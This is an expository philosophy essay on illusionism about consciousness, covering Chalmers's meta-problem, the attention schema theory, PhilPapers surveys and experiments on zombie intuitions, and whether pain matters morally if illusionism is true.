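In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (2018) gave the illusionists' task a more neutral form. His hard problem is to explain why processes in the brain come with experience. The meta-problem is to explain why people think there is a hard problem and why they say, for instance, that experience can't be physical, or that Mary learns something when she first sees red. Saying such things is behaviour, and scientists know in principle how to explain behaviour by finding a mechanism. Chalmers requires an explanation that does not mention experience, which rules out answering that we find pain mysterious because we have noticed that it is mysterious.

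Everyone faces this problem, whatever they believe about experience. Even a dualist who thinks zombies are possible has to explain why a zombie would complain that science can't account for its pain. Chalmers is not an illusionist, but he has said he would be one if he were a materialist. According to the website Closer to Truth, 39 colleagues responded to his paper in a special issue of the journal.

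Two of the questions he raises are good tests for any proposed mechanism. One is why sensations puzzle us more than beliefs do. The woman knows without evidence that she believes Canberra is in Australia, and she can't learn anything about the neurons involved by introspection. Yet few people find it deeply mysterious that a brain could have this belief. If direct access to a state and ignorance of its neurons were enough to make it seem non-physical, beliefs would seem as strange as pains.

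The other question is why people resist illusionism so strongly. Hardly anyone readily accepts that pain is not really in the mind, though many readily accept that the colours they see are not really on the surfaces of things.

In an older proposal, the philosopher David Armstrong compared the sense that experience is non-physical to a stage illusion in which a cloth hides a woman's head and she looks headless. The audience goes from not seeing that she has a head to seeing her as having none. Armstrong suggested that people similarly go from not noticing that experience is a brain process to thinking they notice that it isn't one. Chalmers replies that people don't usually go from not seeing something to thinking it is absent. If a tall man in the next row blocks our view of someone's head, we don't take her to be headless. So an illusionist still has to find out what is special about pain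 that leads people to do this.

### Graziano's attention schema

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano looks for the answer in how the brain controls attention, by which he means the deep processing of some information at the expense of the rest. When the woman's toothache flares up, her brain concentrates on signals from the tooth and she loses track of what her colleague is saying. To control attention, the brain has to monitor it, and Graziano thinks it does so with a simplified model, the attention schema. The model leaves out the neurons and the competition between signals, much as a driver's idea of her car leaves out most of the engine. It describes attention as a kind of private, mental possession of things.

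In his commentary on Frankish's paper, Graziano imagines a robot that has such a model and is looking at an apple. When asked about its awareness of the apple, the robot can draw only on the model. So it reports that its mind takes hold of the apple's colour and shape, and that this mental possession has no properties a physicist could describe. Graziano thinks people talk about consciousness for the same reason.

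Graziano's theory predicts that any machine with the right model of its own attention would confidently claim to be aware. It also predicts that awareness goes together with control of attention, and according to Frankish, Graziano cites experiments that support this. The experiments are evidence that awareness has something to do with controlling attention, but they don't favour illusionism in particular. A physicalist who thinks pain is real could accept all the results and say that they show part of what awareness does.

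Graziano dislikes the word "illusion". He calls consciousness "a useful caricature of something real and mechanistic", because attention exists and the brain's model tracks it well enough. Frankish agrees that the model is not a defect, but he thinks people err when they conclude from it that they are acquainted with an inner world of felt qualities.

Chalmers doubts that the theory explains this conclusion because, he says, Graziano gives very little account of why a simplified model should describe awareness as ethereal or non-physical. A model that merely leaves out neurons doesn't specify what awareness is made of, so the robot might just as well answer that it doesn't know. Chalmers also questions whether attention is what the brain is modelling, since we take ourselves to be conscious of things we see without attending to them. And if the brain saves effort by treating awareness as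 a simple relation to things, it is unclear why it doesn't do the same with belief, making beliefs seem mysterious too.

### Pereboom and the simple qualities of pain

The philosopher Derk Pereboom compares introspection to colour vision. A ripe tomato seems to be covered in a simple red quality, but many philosophers think its surface only has a complicated tendency to reflect light. Pereboom suggests that introspection might mislead us about our own states in the same way. He calls this the qualitative inaccuracy hypothesis and argues that nobody has ruled it out.

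Chalmers explains why a brain might work like this. The visual system has no access to the physics of surfaces, but it needs to track which surfaces are alike. It can give each one a position on a few scales, such as red to green, blue to yellow and dark to light, and treat surfaces with the same position as sharing a quality. The tomato doesn't need to have that quality. The philosopher Richard Hall calls such qualities "dummy properties". The woman's brain also needs to track which of its own states are alike, for instance to tell whether today's ache is the same as yesterday's. It can't inspect its own neurons, so it may record both aches as having a simple quality that neither has.

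On this account, people should find a state mysterious if their brains record it as having a simple quality, as they might with pains, colours and smells. Beliefs are different because the brain can represent them as relations to something complex, such as the thought that the cat is on the mat. The account can therefore explain why beliefs puzzle us less, and Graziano's theory does not explain this.

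It also predicts that a purely physical creature with this kind of coding would be puzzled by its own sensations. *From Sensor Variables to Phenomenal Facts* similarly traces the hard problem to a particular way the brain processes sensory input, and argues that we should expect any agent whose brain works this way to be puzzled about consciousness.

The account works best if experiences seem to us to have simple qualities of their own. Chalmers notes that many philosophers now reject this description. They think that someone who sees a leaf seems to be aware of the leaf's greenness, not of a further green quality in her experience. In that case it is less clear what introspection adds. The account also does little to explain our resistance to illusionism. Pereboom points out that we can check colours from other positions or with instruments, but can't check introspection in these ways. That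 would explain why the woman has never caught herself making a mistake about her pain, but not why she finds the idea of such a mistake absurd.

In her commentary, Balog asked how anyone could have the concept of a felt quality if nobody has ever experienced one. People can form the idea of a unicorn by combining the ideas of a horse and a horn, but the concept of painfulness seems to have no parts. Frankish suspects it has parts we haven't noticed. People with pain asymbolia recognise their pains but no longer find them unpleasant, which suggests that the ordinary concept of pain includes an emotional part that theirs may lack.

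Frankish had already suggested how such a concept might work. A gullible spectator at a séance who says "that kind of ectoplasm" combines a general idea of ghostly stuff with the ability to recognise whatever the medium is holding up. "That kind of felt quality" might similarly combine a general idea of simple inner qualities with the ability to recognise a certain brain state. The concept would then have parts, but Frankish still has to explain where the general idea comes from. He says it might be innate, or people might work it out for themselves or pick it up from others.

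Humphrey has an evolutionary theory of why brains produce this illusion. He thinks sensations developed from an animal's responses to what touched its body. These responses turned inward and formed feedback loops with incoming signals, and the loops seem magical to an animal that monitors them. Natural selection may have favoured this effect because an animal that finds its own sensations wonderful takes more interest in its life and surroundings. The theory doesn't explain in detail why monitoring a feedback loop should produce an impression of pain.

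### The debunking argument

If one of these accounts turned out to be right, illusionists could use it in an argument that Chalmers sets out as follows.

1. Our beliefs about consciousness have a correct explanation that is independent of consciousness.
2. If there is such an explanation, those beliefs are not justified.
3. So our beliefs about consciousness are not justified.

Anyone who accepted this conclusion would have little reason to keep saying that experience exists, even though the conclusion doesn't deny that it does. Philosophers use similar arguments about God and morality. For example, if evolution would have given people their moral beliefs whether or not there were objective moral truths, it would be luck if those beliefs were true.

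The argument depends on what "independent" means. A physicist could explain a man's belief in a table without mentioning the table, but her explanation would still include it, just as a full account of a kettle's molecules includes its temperature. So to debunk the belief, an explanation must do more than leave out the word "experience". It must be one in which experience doesn't cause the belief and isn't identical to, or made up of, anything that does.

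A physicalist who identifies pain with a brain state can therefore accept a complete solution to the meta-problem, as long as that state helps cause our beliefs about pain. *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'* (2019) agrees with Chalmers that explaining our intuitions is the key to the subject, but rejects his objections to this kind of physicalism.

Chalmers has a harder task. He can repeat that acquaintance justifies our beliefs, or say that beliefs about experience partly consist of experience, so nobody can explain them without it. But he admits that even with these replies, if the same mechanisms could have made people say the same things in a world without experience, it seems an uncomfortable coincidence that what we say is true. He thinks the best hope is a view on which experience itself carries out the processes that lead us to talk about it, but says that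 nobody has yet worked out a satisfactory version. Chalmers returned to the subject in *Debunking arguments for illusionism about consciousness* (2020).

To use the argument against a physicalist who thinks pain is real, an illusionist has to add that nothing in the explanation deserves the name "pain". The philosopher Jesse Prinz argued in his commentary that something does, because people learn the word from examples and it refers to whatever physical state those examples have in common. Frankish replied that people may learn a word from examples and still attach a description to it, and that the word becomes misleading if the description is badly wrong. Whether Frankish is right depends on how much of the description has to be true. Pain seems more like heat than like witches. If the woman learned that her idea of pain was wrong, the state that keeps her awake would still be there, and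 she would still need a word for it.

### Whether the illusion of pain must itself hurt

Many philosophers think illusionism refutes itself, because if it seems to someone that her tooth hurts, then it does hurt. Searle had already made this objection to Dennett. Humphrey, whose theory is close to Frankish's, also called it absurd to suppose anyone could experience a feeling that doesn't exist.

Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) repeat the objection in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a report on how to assess whether AI systems are conscious. They write that, according to critics, having the impression that one is in pain is itself an experience, so illusionists presuppose what they deny. They cite Chalmers's 2018 paper for this, but Chalmers says there that strong illusionism is coherent.

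Frankish replies that "seems" has two meanings. It might mean that the woman has an inner state with the same feel as pain. Seeming to hurt would then be the same as hurting, but illusionists deny that anything seems to her in that sense. It might also mean only that her brain represents her as having a painful quality. A representation doesn't need to have the quality it represents, just as the word "red" can be printed in black ink.

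Chalmers gives an example of an illusion that need not be an experience. People mistakenly believe that their visual experience shows them everything in front of them in detail. This mistake requires only a false judgment, not a second, fully detailed experience. A strong illusionist can say that people make the same kind of mistake about all their experiences.

Pereboom would answer the objection differently. He accepts that the illusion of pain also seems to have a feel, and explains this as a further misrepresentation. The series of misrepresentations soon stops, because people don't go on introspecting their own introspection for ever. Frankish finds this coherent but doubts that illusionists need it.

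A critic may still ask who is having the illusion if there is no spectator in a Cartesian theatre. Frankish answers that the woman herself is. Once her brain has represented a painful quality, many separate processes in it react, and this requires no smaller observer inside her.

These replies show that illusionism doesn't contradict itself, but they don't make it easier to believe that a state which only represents painfulness could account for a night of toothache.

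### Why this illusion is so hard to accept

François Kammerer, a philosopher who defends illusionism, thinks that ordinary illusions are a poor model for the illusion of phenomenal consciousness. Someone who measures two lines and finds that they are the same length can accept the measurement, even though one line still looks longer, and can understand how she could have been fooled. But most people can't make sense of the idea that they could seem to be in pain without being in pain. As Frankish reports it, Kammerer explains this by proposing that everyone is born with a simple theory of how minds find out about things.

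1. According to the theory, a misleading experience of something affects us in the same way as an accurate one, except that the thing is not there.
2. When someone has an accurate experience of her own pain, being in pain is part of how she is affected.
3. So a misleading experience of pain would also involve being in pain.
4. But then the pain would be there, and the experience would not be misleading.

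Anyone who thinks in these terms will find illusionism contradictory. Kammerer blames the inborn theory for this. He thinks illusionists should instead use a technical concept of illusion, such as an inaccurate representation that the mind regularly produces and that knowledge can't correct.

Chalmers agrees that this explains some of the resistance, because people do argue that illusionism is incoherent in just this way. But he points out that people resist just as strongly when a philosopher says there are no conscious experiences without mentioning illusions. Kammerer may have explained why one argument against illusionism is attractive, but the woman would probably reject the view before she thought of any argument. As Frankish says, even a full explanation of why people can't believe illusionism would not show that it is true.

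### Whether anything is more certain than pain

Chalmers bases his main argument against strong illusionism on G. E. Moore's proof of an external world, in which Moore pointed to his hands.

1. Pain is something that people sometimes feel.
2. Strong illusionism implies that nobody ever feels it.
3. So strong illusionism is false.

Chalmers thinks the first step, that people feel pain, is more obvious than any philosophical view, including those that lead people to illusionism. An illusionist might reject the second step, that illusionism implies nobody feels pain, and say that people do feel pain in the sense that their brains register damage and try to stop it. Chalmers answers that this isn't the sense in which it is obvious that we feel pain. He thinks a consistent strong illusionist should say outright that nobody feels pain.

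Illusionists can reply that their theory predicts that Chalmers will find it obvious that people feel pain. Chalmers agrees, but says his evidence is that people feel pain, not that he finds it obvious. He concedes that illusionists have the more interesting side of this argument, and that realists can seem to be merely insisting that they are right.

Frankish argues that nobody could be certain in this way without an infallible connection to her pain. No causal process is infallible, so his opponents have to rely on acquaintance. He adds that acquaintance requires a subject that exists before the brain has represented anything or made it available for thought and action, and this subject looks very much like Ryle's ghost in the machine.

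*How can you be so sure?* (2022) defends illusionism by arguing that people who use Chalmers's argument can't maintain that its crucial premise has the kind of support they need. Balog (2023), in *The Abolition of Phenomena*, argues against strong illusionism by a priori reasoning alone. In her 2016 commentary, she had said that the dispute comes down to how much authority people give to introspection and to scientific theory. Frankish agreed and chose science because there is plenty of evidence that introspection is unreliable.

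Some of this evidence comes from change blindness. If a brief blank separates repeated showings of a picture, people can fail to notice that part of it keeps changing colour. Afterwards they find it hard to say whether their experience changed each time. But being unsure about that is very different from being wrong about a toothache that has kept someone awake all night.

Amber Ross, another commentator, accepts that it is very hard to describe a plausible case in which someone is wrong about an experience she is attending to. Ross thinks this supports illusionism. Real things don't depend on what people believe about them, whereas a character in a novel has whatever features the author gives him. If someone's pain always matches her beliefs about it, Ross suggests, the pain is more like the character. But the pain might cause those beliefs, in which case the match would be no reason to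 think the pain unreal.

A woman with a toothache can be certain that her tooth hurts without knowing what hurting is. Frankish doesn't deny that something is wrong, so her certainty counts against him only if she is also certain that her pain has a felt quality and doesn't merely seem to have one. She can't settle this by paying closer attention to her tooth, because illusionists and their opponents expect her to find the same thing.

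### Illusion and the evidence for physics

James Tartaglia agrees with Frankish that felt qualities are an illusion, but thinks this is a reason to reject physicalism. As Frankish reports his argument, people arrived at their physical picture of the world by trusting experience. If experience is an illusion, they can't be confident in that picture, including the account of the brain that leads physicalists to illusionism. Tartaglia doesn't want anyone to give up science. He concludes that a further reality must lie behind both experience and the physical world, though he says we can know nothing substantive about it.

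Frankish replies that only the felt quality is an illusion. If the woman judges that there is a red postbox across the road, and by "red" she means that its surface reflects light in a certain way, she may well be right. She would be wrong only if she added that her experience had a reddish feel. Evolution has shaped our senses to track things around us, such as predators and food, and scientists have found ways to correct their errors.

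This seems a good answer. A chemist who reads a thermometer needs her eyes and brain to register where the mercury stands. If a colleague saw all colours inverted, he would still write down the same number. Tartaglia's objection would be serious if illusionists thought perception was generally unreliable, but they think this about introspection.

The objection has more force in the study of consciousness, where scientists rely on what people say about their experiences. Frankish, following Dennett, treats these reports as evidence of how things seem to people, much as an anthropologist can record what villagers believe about a forest god without believing in the god.

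### How much illusionists have explained

Illusionists have not yet explained the illusion. Frankish says that they can at best offer "vague sketches" of how it arises, and that they don't claim to have explained any specific feature of conscious experience, only that theirs is the most promising line of research. He is optimistic because it is usually easier to create the illusion of magic than to do real magic. He also hopes that people who learn enough about the brain will see their own inner lives differently, just as someone who knows how a trick works can watch the conjurer's hands.

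The comparison with conjuring gives illusionists limited encouragement, because a conjurer's audience can already see and hear, and he only has to mislead them about what they are seeing. Illusionists have to explain how people with no felt qualities could think they had them. Prinz suspects that this may be no easier than explaining experience, and nobody can show that he is wrong until there is a detailed theory of how the illusion arises.

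According to Chalmers, an illusionist theory would have to explain how having a mind without experience could be *like this*, and an account of what people say and judge seems to miss the point. He thinks that people who believe in experience must also explain how it is closely tied to the processes that make us talk about it. In 2018, he concluded that neither side had a truly satisfactory answer and that finding one would take major new ideas.

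In 2026 Chandaria and colleagues still described illusionism in the terms Frankish introduced ten years earlier. They point out that illusionists need to distinguish processes that give a creature the impression of having experiences from processes that don't, and they look to scientific theories of consciousness to find the difference.

Chalmers suggests that researchers could also build computer models that produce reports about consciousness like those people make. This would fairly test Graziano's or Pereboom's account only if the system became puzzled about its own states without having learned from people that such states are puzzling. If it did, the mechanism would be enough to produce the belief in felt qualities. An illusionist would have good reason to think the same mechanism produces the belief in us, but would still have to show that pain plays no part in the process.

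## Surveys and experiments on the intuition that a copy could lack experience, 2001–2026

Illusionists want to explain a belief they think almost everyone holds. For a long time, they and their opponents judged how common it was mainly from their own reactions and those of colleagues and students. Dennett (2001), in *The Zombic Hunch*, named the feeling behind it, that a creature could do everything we do and still have no experience. In another paper from that year, he described how the hunch leads people to resist scientific theories. On one such theory, the woman's toothache consists in information about her tooth becoming available to many processes in her brain at once. People with the hunch accept that the information becomes available, but think this must then cause something further, the actual hurting. Dennett thought the availability was itself the conscious state.

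Dennett acknowledged the hunch's strength, calling it visceral and "almost entirely a-rational". He quoted the philosopher William Lycan, who had complained in 1987 that people at his lectures praised his cleverness and then told him his arguments were beside the point. Dennett still predicted that the hunch would fade. He thought mechanical theories might still seem to people to leave something out, but that they would learn not to trust this impression.

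### What philosophers answer

PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, has twice asked philosophers whether zombies are possible. It surveyed 931 people at 99 leading departments in 2009 and 1,785 people from a much wider range of departments in 2020. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* warns against comparing the full 2020 figures with those from 2009, so the table also gives the 2020 answers from departments like those in the first survey.

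| Answer about zombies | 2009 | 2020, similar departments | 2020, all departments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconceivable | 16.0% | 13.1% | 16.4% |
| Conceivable but not metaphysically possible | 35.6% | 36.9% | 36.5% |
| Metaphysically possible | 23.3% | 19.9% | 24.4% |
| Other | 25.1% | 30.1% | 24.2% |
| Number of philosophers | 931 | 648 | 1,610 |

The first two columns include people who skipped the question under "other". The last column excludes them and adds up to slightly more than 100% because people could choose more than one answer.

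These figures don't show the hunch fading. At similar departments, fewer philosophers called zombies possible in 2020 than in 2009, but fewer also called them inconceivable, which was Dennett's answer. Among people who took both surveys, the share who thought zombies possible rose slightly, from 20.2% to 21.7%. Eleven years is a short time for a hunch to fade, though, and the question doesn't measure it directly, because someone can feel it strongly and still answer that zombies are impossible.

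In the 2020 survey, 62.4% of 998 philosophers said there is a hard problem of consciousness and 29.8% said there is not. Asked which theory of consciousness they favoured, 33.0% of 1,020 philosophers chose functionalism, 22.0% dualism, 13.3% the identity theory and 7.6% panpsychism, the view that consciousness is found throughout nature. Only 4.5%, or 46 people, chose eliminativism. So most philosophers who deny that there is a hard problem don't seem to think they are denying consciousness. However, illusionism was not a listed answer, and since Frankish rejects the word "eliminativism", some illusionists may have chosen functionalism or "other".

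About 60% of philosophers think zombies are at least conceivable and only a quarter think they are possible, but neither figure is much evidence for or against zombies. Agreement is better evidence when people reach the same answer independently, as when witnesses who have never met describe the same car. Philosophers read the same articles, and many first heard of zombies in a class where the teacher explained why they are supposed to be conceivable. People who find the puzzle gripping are also more likely to become philosophers of mind.

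Philosophers' answers to different questions also tend to be correlated. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, belief in God had a correlation of −0.52 with physicalism, which is strong for a survey of this kind. A philosopher who thinks zombies are possible may have reached that view by imagining one carefully, or may have rejected physicalism for other reasons and answered accordingly. Only 23% of the invited philosophers completed the survey, and it is hard to know how many of them took "conceivable" in the strict sense.

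### Robots that see red

The reactions of people who have never studied philosophy might be a better guide to whether the intuition is natural. In 2010 Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery published experiments on whether such people have the philosophers' concept of experience. They described a simple robot carrying out a task with coloured boxes and asked some participants whether it saw red. They told others that the robot had received an electric shock and asked whether it felt pain. For comparison, they asked the same questions about a human.

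Philosophers tended to deny both that the robot saw red and that it felt pain, while other people tended to say that it saw red but did not feel pain. Sytsma and Machery argued that if ordinary people had the philosophers' concept of experience, which includes both seeing red and feeling pain as standard examples, they should have treated the two cases alike. They proposed that people without philosophical training group mental states by whether they are pleasant or unpleasant. In 2019, Sytsma and Ozdemir extended this work to participants from different cultures and again concluded that the philosophers' concept is not widespread.

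A simpler explanation for the difference is that participants used "see" to mean "detect". People usually mean only this when they say that a camera sees them or that an automatic door saw them coming. Participants could therefore say that the robot saw red without having any view about whether red looked like anything to it. "Feels pain" has no such everyday use for machines. If this explanation is right, the experiment shows something about the word "see", and the participants may have the concept of experience after all.

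We also learn little about copies from these results. The robot was nothing like a person in its behaviour, let alone its inner organisation, so a functionalist could agree that it felt no pain. The participants' denial is at least compatible with the hunch, since they may have thought that a machine could react to damage without feeling pain.

Work that Rodrigo Díaz published in 2021 is more relevant to illusionism. He tested whether people think consciousness is especially hard to explain, as Chalmers's meta-problem assumes, and concluded that this intuition is not widespread. This counts against the claim that the hard problem is obvious to everyone with an inner life. But participants might think that explaining pain means saying what causes it and what it makes people do, and Chalmers agrees that science can explain pain in that sense. People have to notice that there is another question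 before they can find the hard problem hard, and many may never have thought about it.

### Whether the word "zombie" makes the difference

Dennett had accused believers in zombies of imagining something that breaks their own definition. In *Zombie Intuitions*, Fischer and Sytsma (2021) tested whether the word "zombie" might be partly to blame.

Fischer and Sytsma's explanation starts with how people read. People who read about a tomato assume it is red unless the text describes it as green. A word brings typical features to mind within about a quarter of a second, and readers can usually discard any that don't fit. Discarding them is harder when a word has several related senses and one is far more familiar than the rest. In a random sample of 500 sentences containing "zombie" from a large collection of American English, Fischer and Sytsma found that over 80% used the word in the Hollywood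 sense. In a related study, the words used most like it included "undead", "vampire" and "ghoul".

1. In its familiar sense, "zombie" calls up a rotting body, a lifeless face, slow movements and a lack of conscious experience.
2. In the philosophical sense, a zombie has a healthy human body and behaves normally, but still lacks conscious experience.
3. So a reader of philosophy has to discard some of the familiar features and keep others.
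4. These features usually occur together, so each one she keeps helps to bring the others back to mind.
5. So she never quite discards the lifeless face and the slow movements, and they influence her judgement even though the definition rules them out.

If this is right, readers who agree that the woman's zombie copy feels nothing may be half imagining a blank, shuffling figure. They can easily believe that such a figure feels nothing, but it isn't a copy of the woman.

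To test this, Fischer and Sytsma adapted a procedure from Chalmers, because a preliminary study had shown that people without philosophical training can't competently answer the question of whether zombies are conceivable. Participants read a story and tried to imagine the situation it described. They then judged whether, if the situation were real, there would be creatures with bodies and behaviour like ours but no conscious experience. Some read about "zombies" and others about "duplicates".

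The wording affected the results as Fischer and Sytsma had predicted. According to The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Fischer & Sytsma's “Zombie Intuitions”*, only a small minority of participants found the creatures conceivable when the story called them duplicates. Fischer and Sytsma concluded that the intuition behind the copy argument is unreliable, and that the hard problem may rest on that intuition.

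Chalmers (2022), in *Comments on Fischer and Sytsma (2021)*, was sceptical because philosophers had made the same argument for years using Block's "absent qualia" and Campbell's "imitation man", and he didn't think those labels had made it noticeably less effective. This is a fair point about philosophers, whom Fischer and Sytsma did not test in this way, but neither label is neutral. "Absent qualia" states that something is missing, and people expect an imitation to lack something that the original has. Stout's world without experience is a better test, because he gave its inhabitants no special name. He expected common sense to find it incredible, and the participants who read about duplicates seem to have thought roughly the same.

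Frankish (2022) objected that "duplicate" might be misleading too. The copy argument concerns a bare physical duplicate, in a world that may have different laws of nature. He compared the task to imagining duplicate fire that doesn't burn. A participant who reads about a duplicate of the woman may instead assume that everything about her is copied, or that a brain like hers would produce the same experiences. Either assumption would lead the participant to say that the duplicate is conscious.

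This objection is stronger than Chalmers's, because Chalmers thinks that in our world a physical duplicate of the woman would feel her toothache. A dualist could therefore give the same answer as most of the participants. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to tell people that the laws of nature might be different, and check that they had understood.

Another difficulty, mentioned in the symposium's introduction, is that readers sometimes fail to combine information from different parts of a story. Someone who reads that a duplicate has no experience and then says it does may have found the description incoherent, or may just have forgotten part of it.

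*All is Dark Inside* (Liu 2022) describes the finding as one about what is conceivable at first sight. In Chalmers's procedure, a first reaction counts as evidence only if the person still accepts it on reflection and nobody finds a good objection to it. The experiment measured first reactions, so it gives good evidence that the word "zombie" affects people's answers, but weaker evidence that most people find an exact copy without experience inconceivable. Sytsma took part in three of the four studies of ordinary people described here, so replications by other researchers would help.

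### What a rare intuition would mean for each side

If later studies confirm that few people share the intuition unless the wording suggests it, defenders of the copy argument could no longer say that its second step, that a copy without experience is conceivable, is obvious. But popular opinion doesn't settle what is conceivable in the strict sense, so most people's refusal to accept a copy without pain would not show that the idea is contradictory. Chalmers would lose some support for the step, but he has other arguments for it, including the one from Block's crowd, which doesn't use the word "zombie".

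The result would also be a problem for illusionists. Frankish, Graziano and Pereboom all look for the source of the illusion in the way human brains represent their own states, so if they are right, nearly everyone should have it. Williams and Barwich say that Dennett and his critics agree that experience seems to have private, indescribable qualities, and disagree only about what to make of this. If most people have no such impression, a mechanism that every brain shares would predict an illusion that most people don't have. The belief would look more like a theoretical mistake that some philosophers learned from one another, which is not how Frankish wanted people to think of it.

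That would not show that a perfect copy could lack something. Someone who denies this could explain the belief by training and misleading words, without a theory of introspection. Her case would then be easier to make without illusionism.

Illusionists can reply that having an illusion is different from drawing philosophical conclusions from it. A child can see a stick look bent in water without wondering how water could bend wood. The woman's brain may represent her toothache as a simple, painful quality even if she has never asked how such a quality could fit into physics and would say that her duplicate must be in pain too. This reply is reasonable, but it means that people's answers about duplicates and robots can't show whether they have the illusion. Illusionists need experiments on how people describe their own pains, without leading questions.

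Fischer and Sytsma's explanation also debunks much less than illusionists need. It may account for a reader's belief that a copy of the woman could lack pain, but it doesn't account for the woman's belief that her own tooth hurts, which doesn't depend on the word "zombie" or on horror films.

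## Whether pain matters if illusionism is true

The woman with toothache believes that her tooth hurts and that this is bad. Some philosophers reject illusionism because they think it would make both beliefs false. Galen Strawson wrote in 2018 that if Dennett was right, "no one has ever really suffered", despite all the disease, famine, slavery and torture in history. He hoped the idea would never convince a roboticist with great power over people's lives. Kammerer, himself an illusionist, takes the worry seriously in *The Normative Challenge for Illusionist Views of Consciousness* (2019).

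1. Pain is bad only because of how it feels.
2. If illusionism is true, no pain has ever had a felt quality.
3. So if illusionism is true, no pain has ever been bad.
4. Some pain has been bad.
5. So illusionism is false.

Kammerer separates two claims that people tend to treat as one. The first is that some feelings, such as agony, would be bad in themselves. The second, which the word "only" in step 1 adds, is that nothing without feeling is good or bad in itself. An illusionist who accepted both would have to conclude that nothing matters, including friendship, knowledge and the woman's toothache. Kammerer doesn't assume that this conclusion is false, since some philosophers have argued on other grounds that nothing has value, but he thinks it would be hard to live with.

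The first claim is harder to give up. Kammerer supports it with the case of Piotr, who has a rare disease that wakes him every night. He spends an hour in the worst pain imaginable, unable to move or speak, then goes back to sleep and by morning has forgotten everything. The pain leaves no trauma and doesn't change how he behaves, yet almost everyone would say the hour was terrible because of what he felt. Even an illusionist can say this about an imaginary Piotr whose pain has a real felt quality, just as someone who doesn't believe in dragons can agree that a dragon would be frightening. But she thinks nobody's pain is like that, so she needs another account of what is bad about the pain people actually have.

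### Pain as distress and unsatisfied desire

One reply uses Dennett's account to reject step 1. On that account, pain consists of its many effects and the states that produce them. Suppose the woman's toothache becomes agonising and her dentist tells her that its painfulness is an illusion. Even if he is right, she still can't think about anything else, and she still wants it to stop more than she wants anything else. His claim gives neither of them a reason to forgo the anaesthetic.

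Luke Muehlhauser described the thought behind this reply in a 2017 report on which beings matter morally. He sprains his ankle playing soccer, doesn't notice for five seconds, and then feels a rush of pain. Whatever this is, he hopes nothing like it happens to fish, and he doesn't need a theory of pain to hope that. Kammerer points out that Muehlhauser was reporting an intuition, not his considered view, but thinks the position would attract some illusionists.

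An illusionist still has to say which part of this complicated state makes it bad, and a list of firing neurons doesn't answer that. Kammerer thinks the best answer is that pain includes an unsatisfied desire for it to stop, or an attitude of dislike. This fits the case of a masochist who enjoys an ache and wants it to continue, because it is doubtful that anything bad is happening to him.

Kammerer suspects, however, that people who find this answer natural are still imagining desires that feel like something. He tests the answer with two variations on Piotr. Zombie Piotr, a copy who feels nothing, judges in a functional sense that everything is awful and longs for it to end. Andrei's brain is in exactly the same state, but he feels an hour of bliss. If only the unsatisfied desire mattered, all three men would be equally badly off. Kammerer finds this conclusion unacceptable for Andrei.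 He can feel some pity for Zombie Piotr, but Piotr's night seems worse to him.

These cases challenge only illusionists who accept the copy argument's premise that a copy without experience is conceivable. Kammerer says he is assuming that zombies are conceivable, and Andrei's case requires more than that, because his bliss has to coexist with every effect of agony. Dennett would deny that anyone has managed to imagine this.

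Anaesthesia raises a different problem. A patient in surgery may have brain states that register the damage without her being conscious of any pain, and hardly anyone worries about them. If an unsatisfied desire is enough to make pain bad, and unconscious pain involves one too, then perhaps we should worry. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, who is not an illusionist, partly accepts this and holds that unconscious and conscious pain differ less in their harm than people think. An illusionist who follows Dennett has a better answer. The patient doesn't dread the next incision, lose track of her thoughts or plead with anyone to stop, so most of what makes the toothache bad is missing. On this view the two cases differ greatly, but only in degree.

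If this reply is right, a functional copy of the woman is as badly off as she is, because it has the same distress and the same desire for relief.

### Whether pain is less bad than people think

Kammerer prefers to accept that illusionism changes some of our moral views. He finds it very hard to deny that a real felt quality of agony would be bad in itself. If so, pain without that quality should be less bad than pain with it. An illusionist could avoid this conclusion only by saying that something else about each pain always makes it exactly as bad as the felt quality would have, which Kammerer thinks would be an amazing coincidence. So he expects that pain is not as bad as we thought, and recognises that this might apply to torture and factory farming too.

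It isn't obvious how the dentist should respond. He could give pains, pleasures and similar states less weight, all by the same proportion, so that agony would still be far worse than the prick of a needle. But Kammerer notes that this works only if nothing else has value. If knowledge matters for its own sake and keeps its full value, an experiment that hurts animals and teaches us a little would become easier to justify, which would be disturbing.

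One could reply that people seem to have learned how bad toothache is by having it. If illusionists are right, the toothache they had was a state without a felt quality, so their estimate of its badness was always an estimate of that state, and they have no reason to lower it. Kammerer would answer that we don't learn how bad pain is just by observing our own pains. Nobody has spent a night like Piotr's, yet we know at once that it would be terrible, so the judgement must come from our concept of pain, which according to illusionists describes something that doesn't exist. But we may instead extrapolate from the toothaches we have had, in which case our judgement about Piotr still depends on real pain.

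Kammerer also considers the possibility that nobody fully believes illusionism. An illusionist who compares Piotr with Zombie Piotr may still have a gut feeling that her own pain is like Piotr's, and so that the zombie lacks something she has. If she could shake off that feeling, she would see Zombie Piotr's night as an ordinary case of terrible pain. It may help her to think of painfulness as something her brain represents, like a storm in a novel, rather than something that really exists. Kammerer thinks this is the most attractive way for an illusionist to deny that felt qualities would matter. But he doesn't find that his own intuition disappears when he is most convinced of illusionism, and a theory that nobody can fully believe is hard to test this way.

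Whichever side is right about how bad pain is, the answer applies equally to the woman and the functional copy. If illusionism is true, neither's agony has a felt quality, so that lack is no more a reason to discount the copy's agony than to discount hers.

### What people owe the copy

Many people would treat the copy worse because they think it feels nothing. Chalmers illustrates this intuition in *Sentience and Moral Status* by asking whether to steer a runaway trolley toward one conscious human being or five zombies. He would save the human being. He is much less sure about a choice between one conscious chicken and a planet of zombies. In practice he would kill the chicken, partly because even a small chance that zombies matter would make killing a planet of them a terrible risk.

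Chalmers grants, at least for the sake of argument, that zombies have desires. He suspects that satisfying a creature's desire matters only if the creature is conscious, because nothing is meaningful to a creature without consciousness. That would explain why the woman's wish for relief gives the dentist a moral reason to help, while her zombie copy's wish may not.

An illusionist can't draw this line. If nobody has experience in Chalmers's sense, the person on the first track has nothing that the five on the second track lack, and the usual reasons for saving five people instead of one apply. This removes a reason for treating the copy worse than the original, but it doesn't show that the copy should be treated well, since someone who thinks that nothing matters will also treat the two alike. To show that, an illusionist also needs the premise that distress or unsatisfied desire is bad.

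The dentist may also have other reasons for putting the woman first, since she has promised to treat her and the woman's children depend on her. A copy that matches only behaviour might have no desires, if its words come from an enormous table of answers and nothing inside it plays the part of wanting the pain to stop. Illusionism gives no reason to think such a system is suffering.

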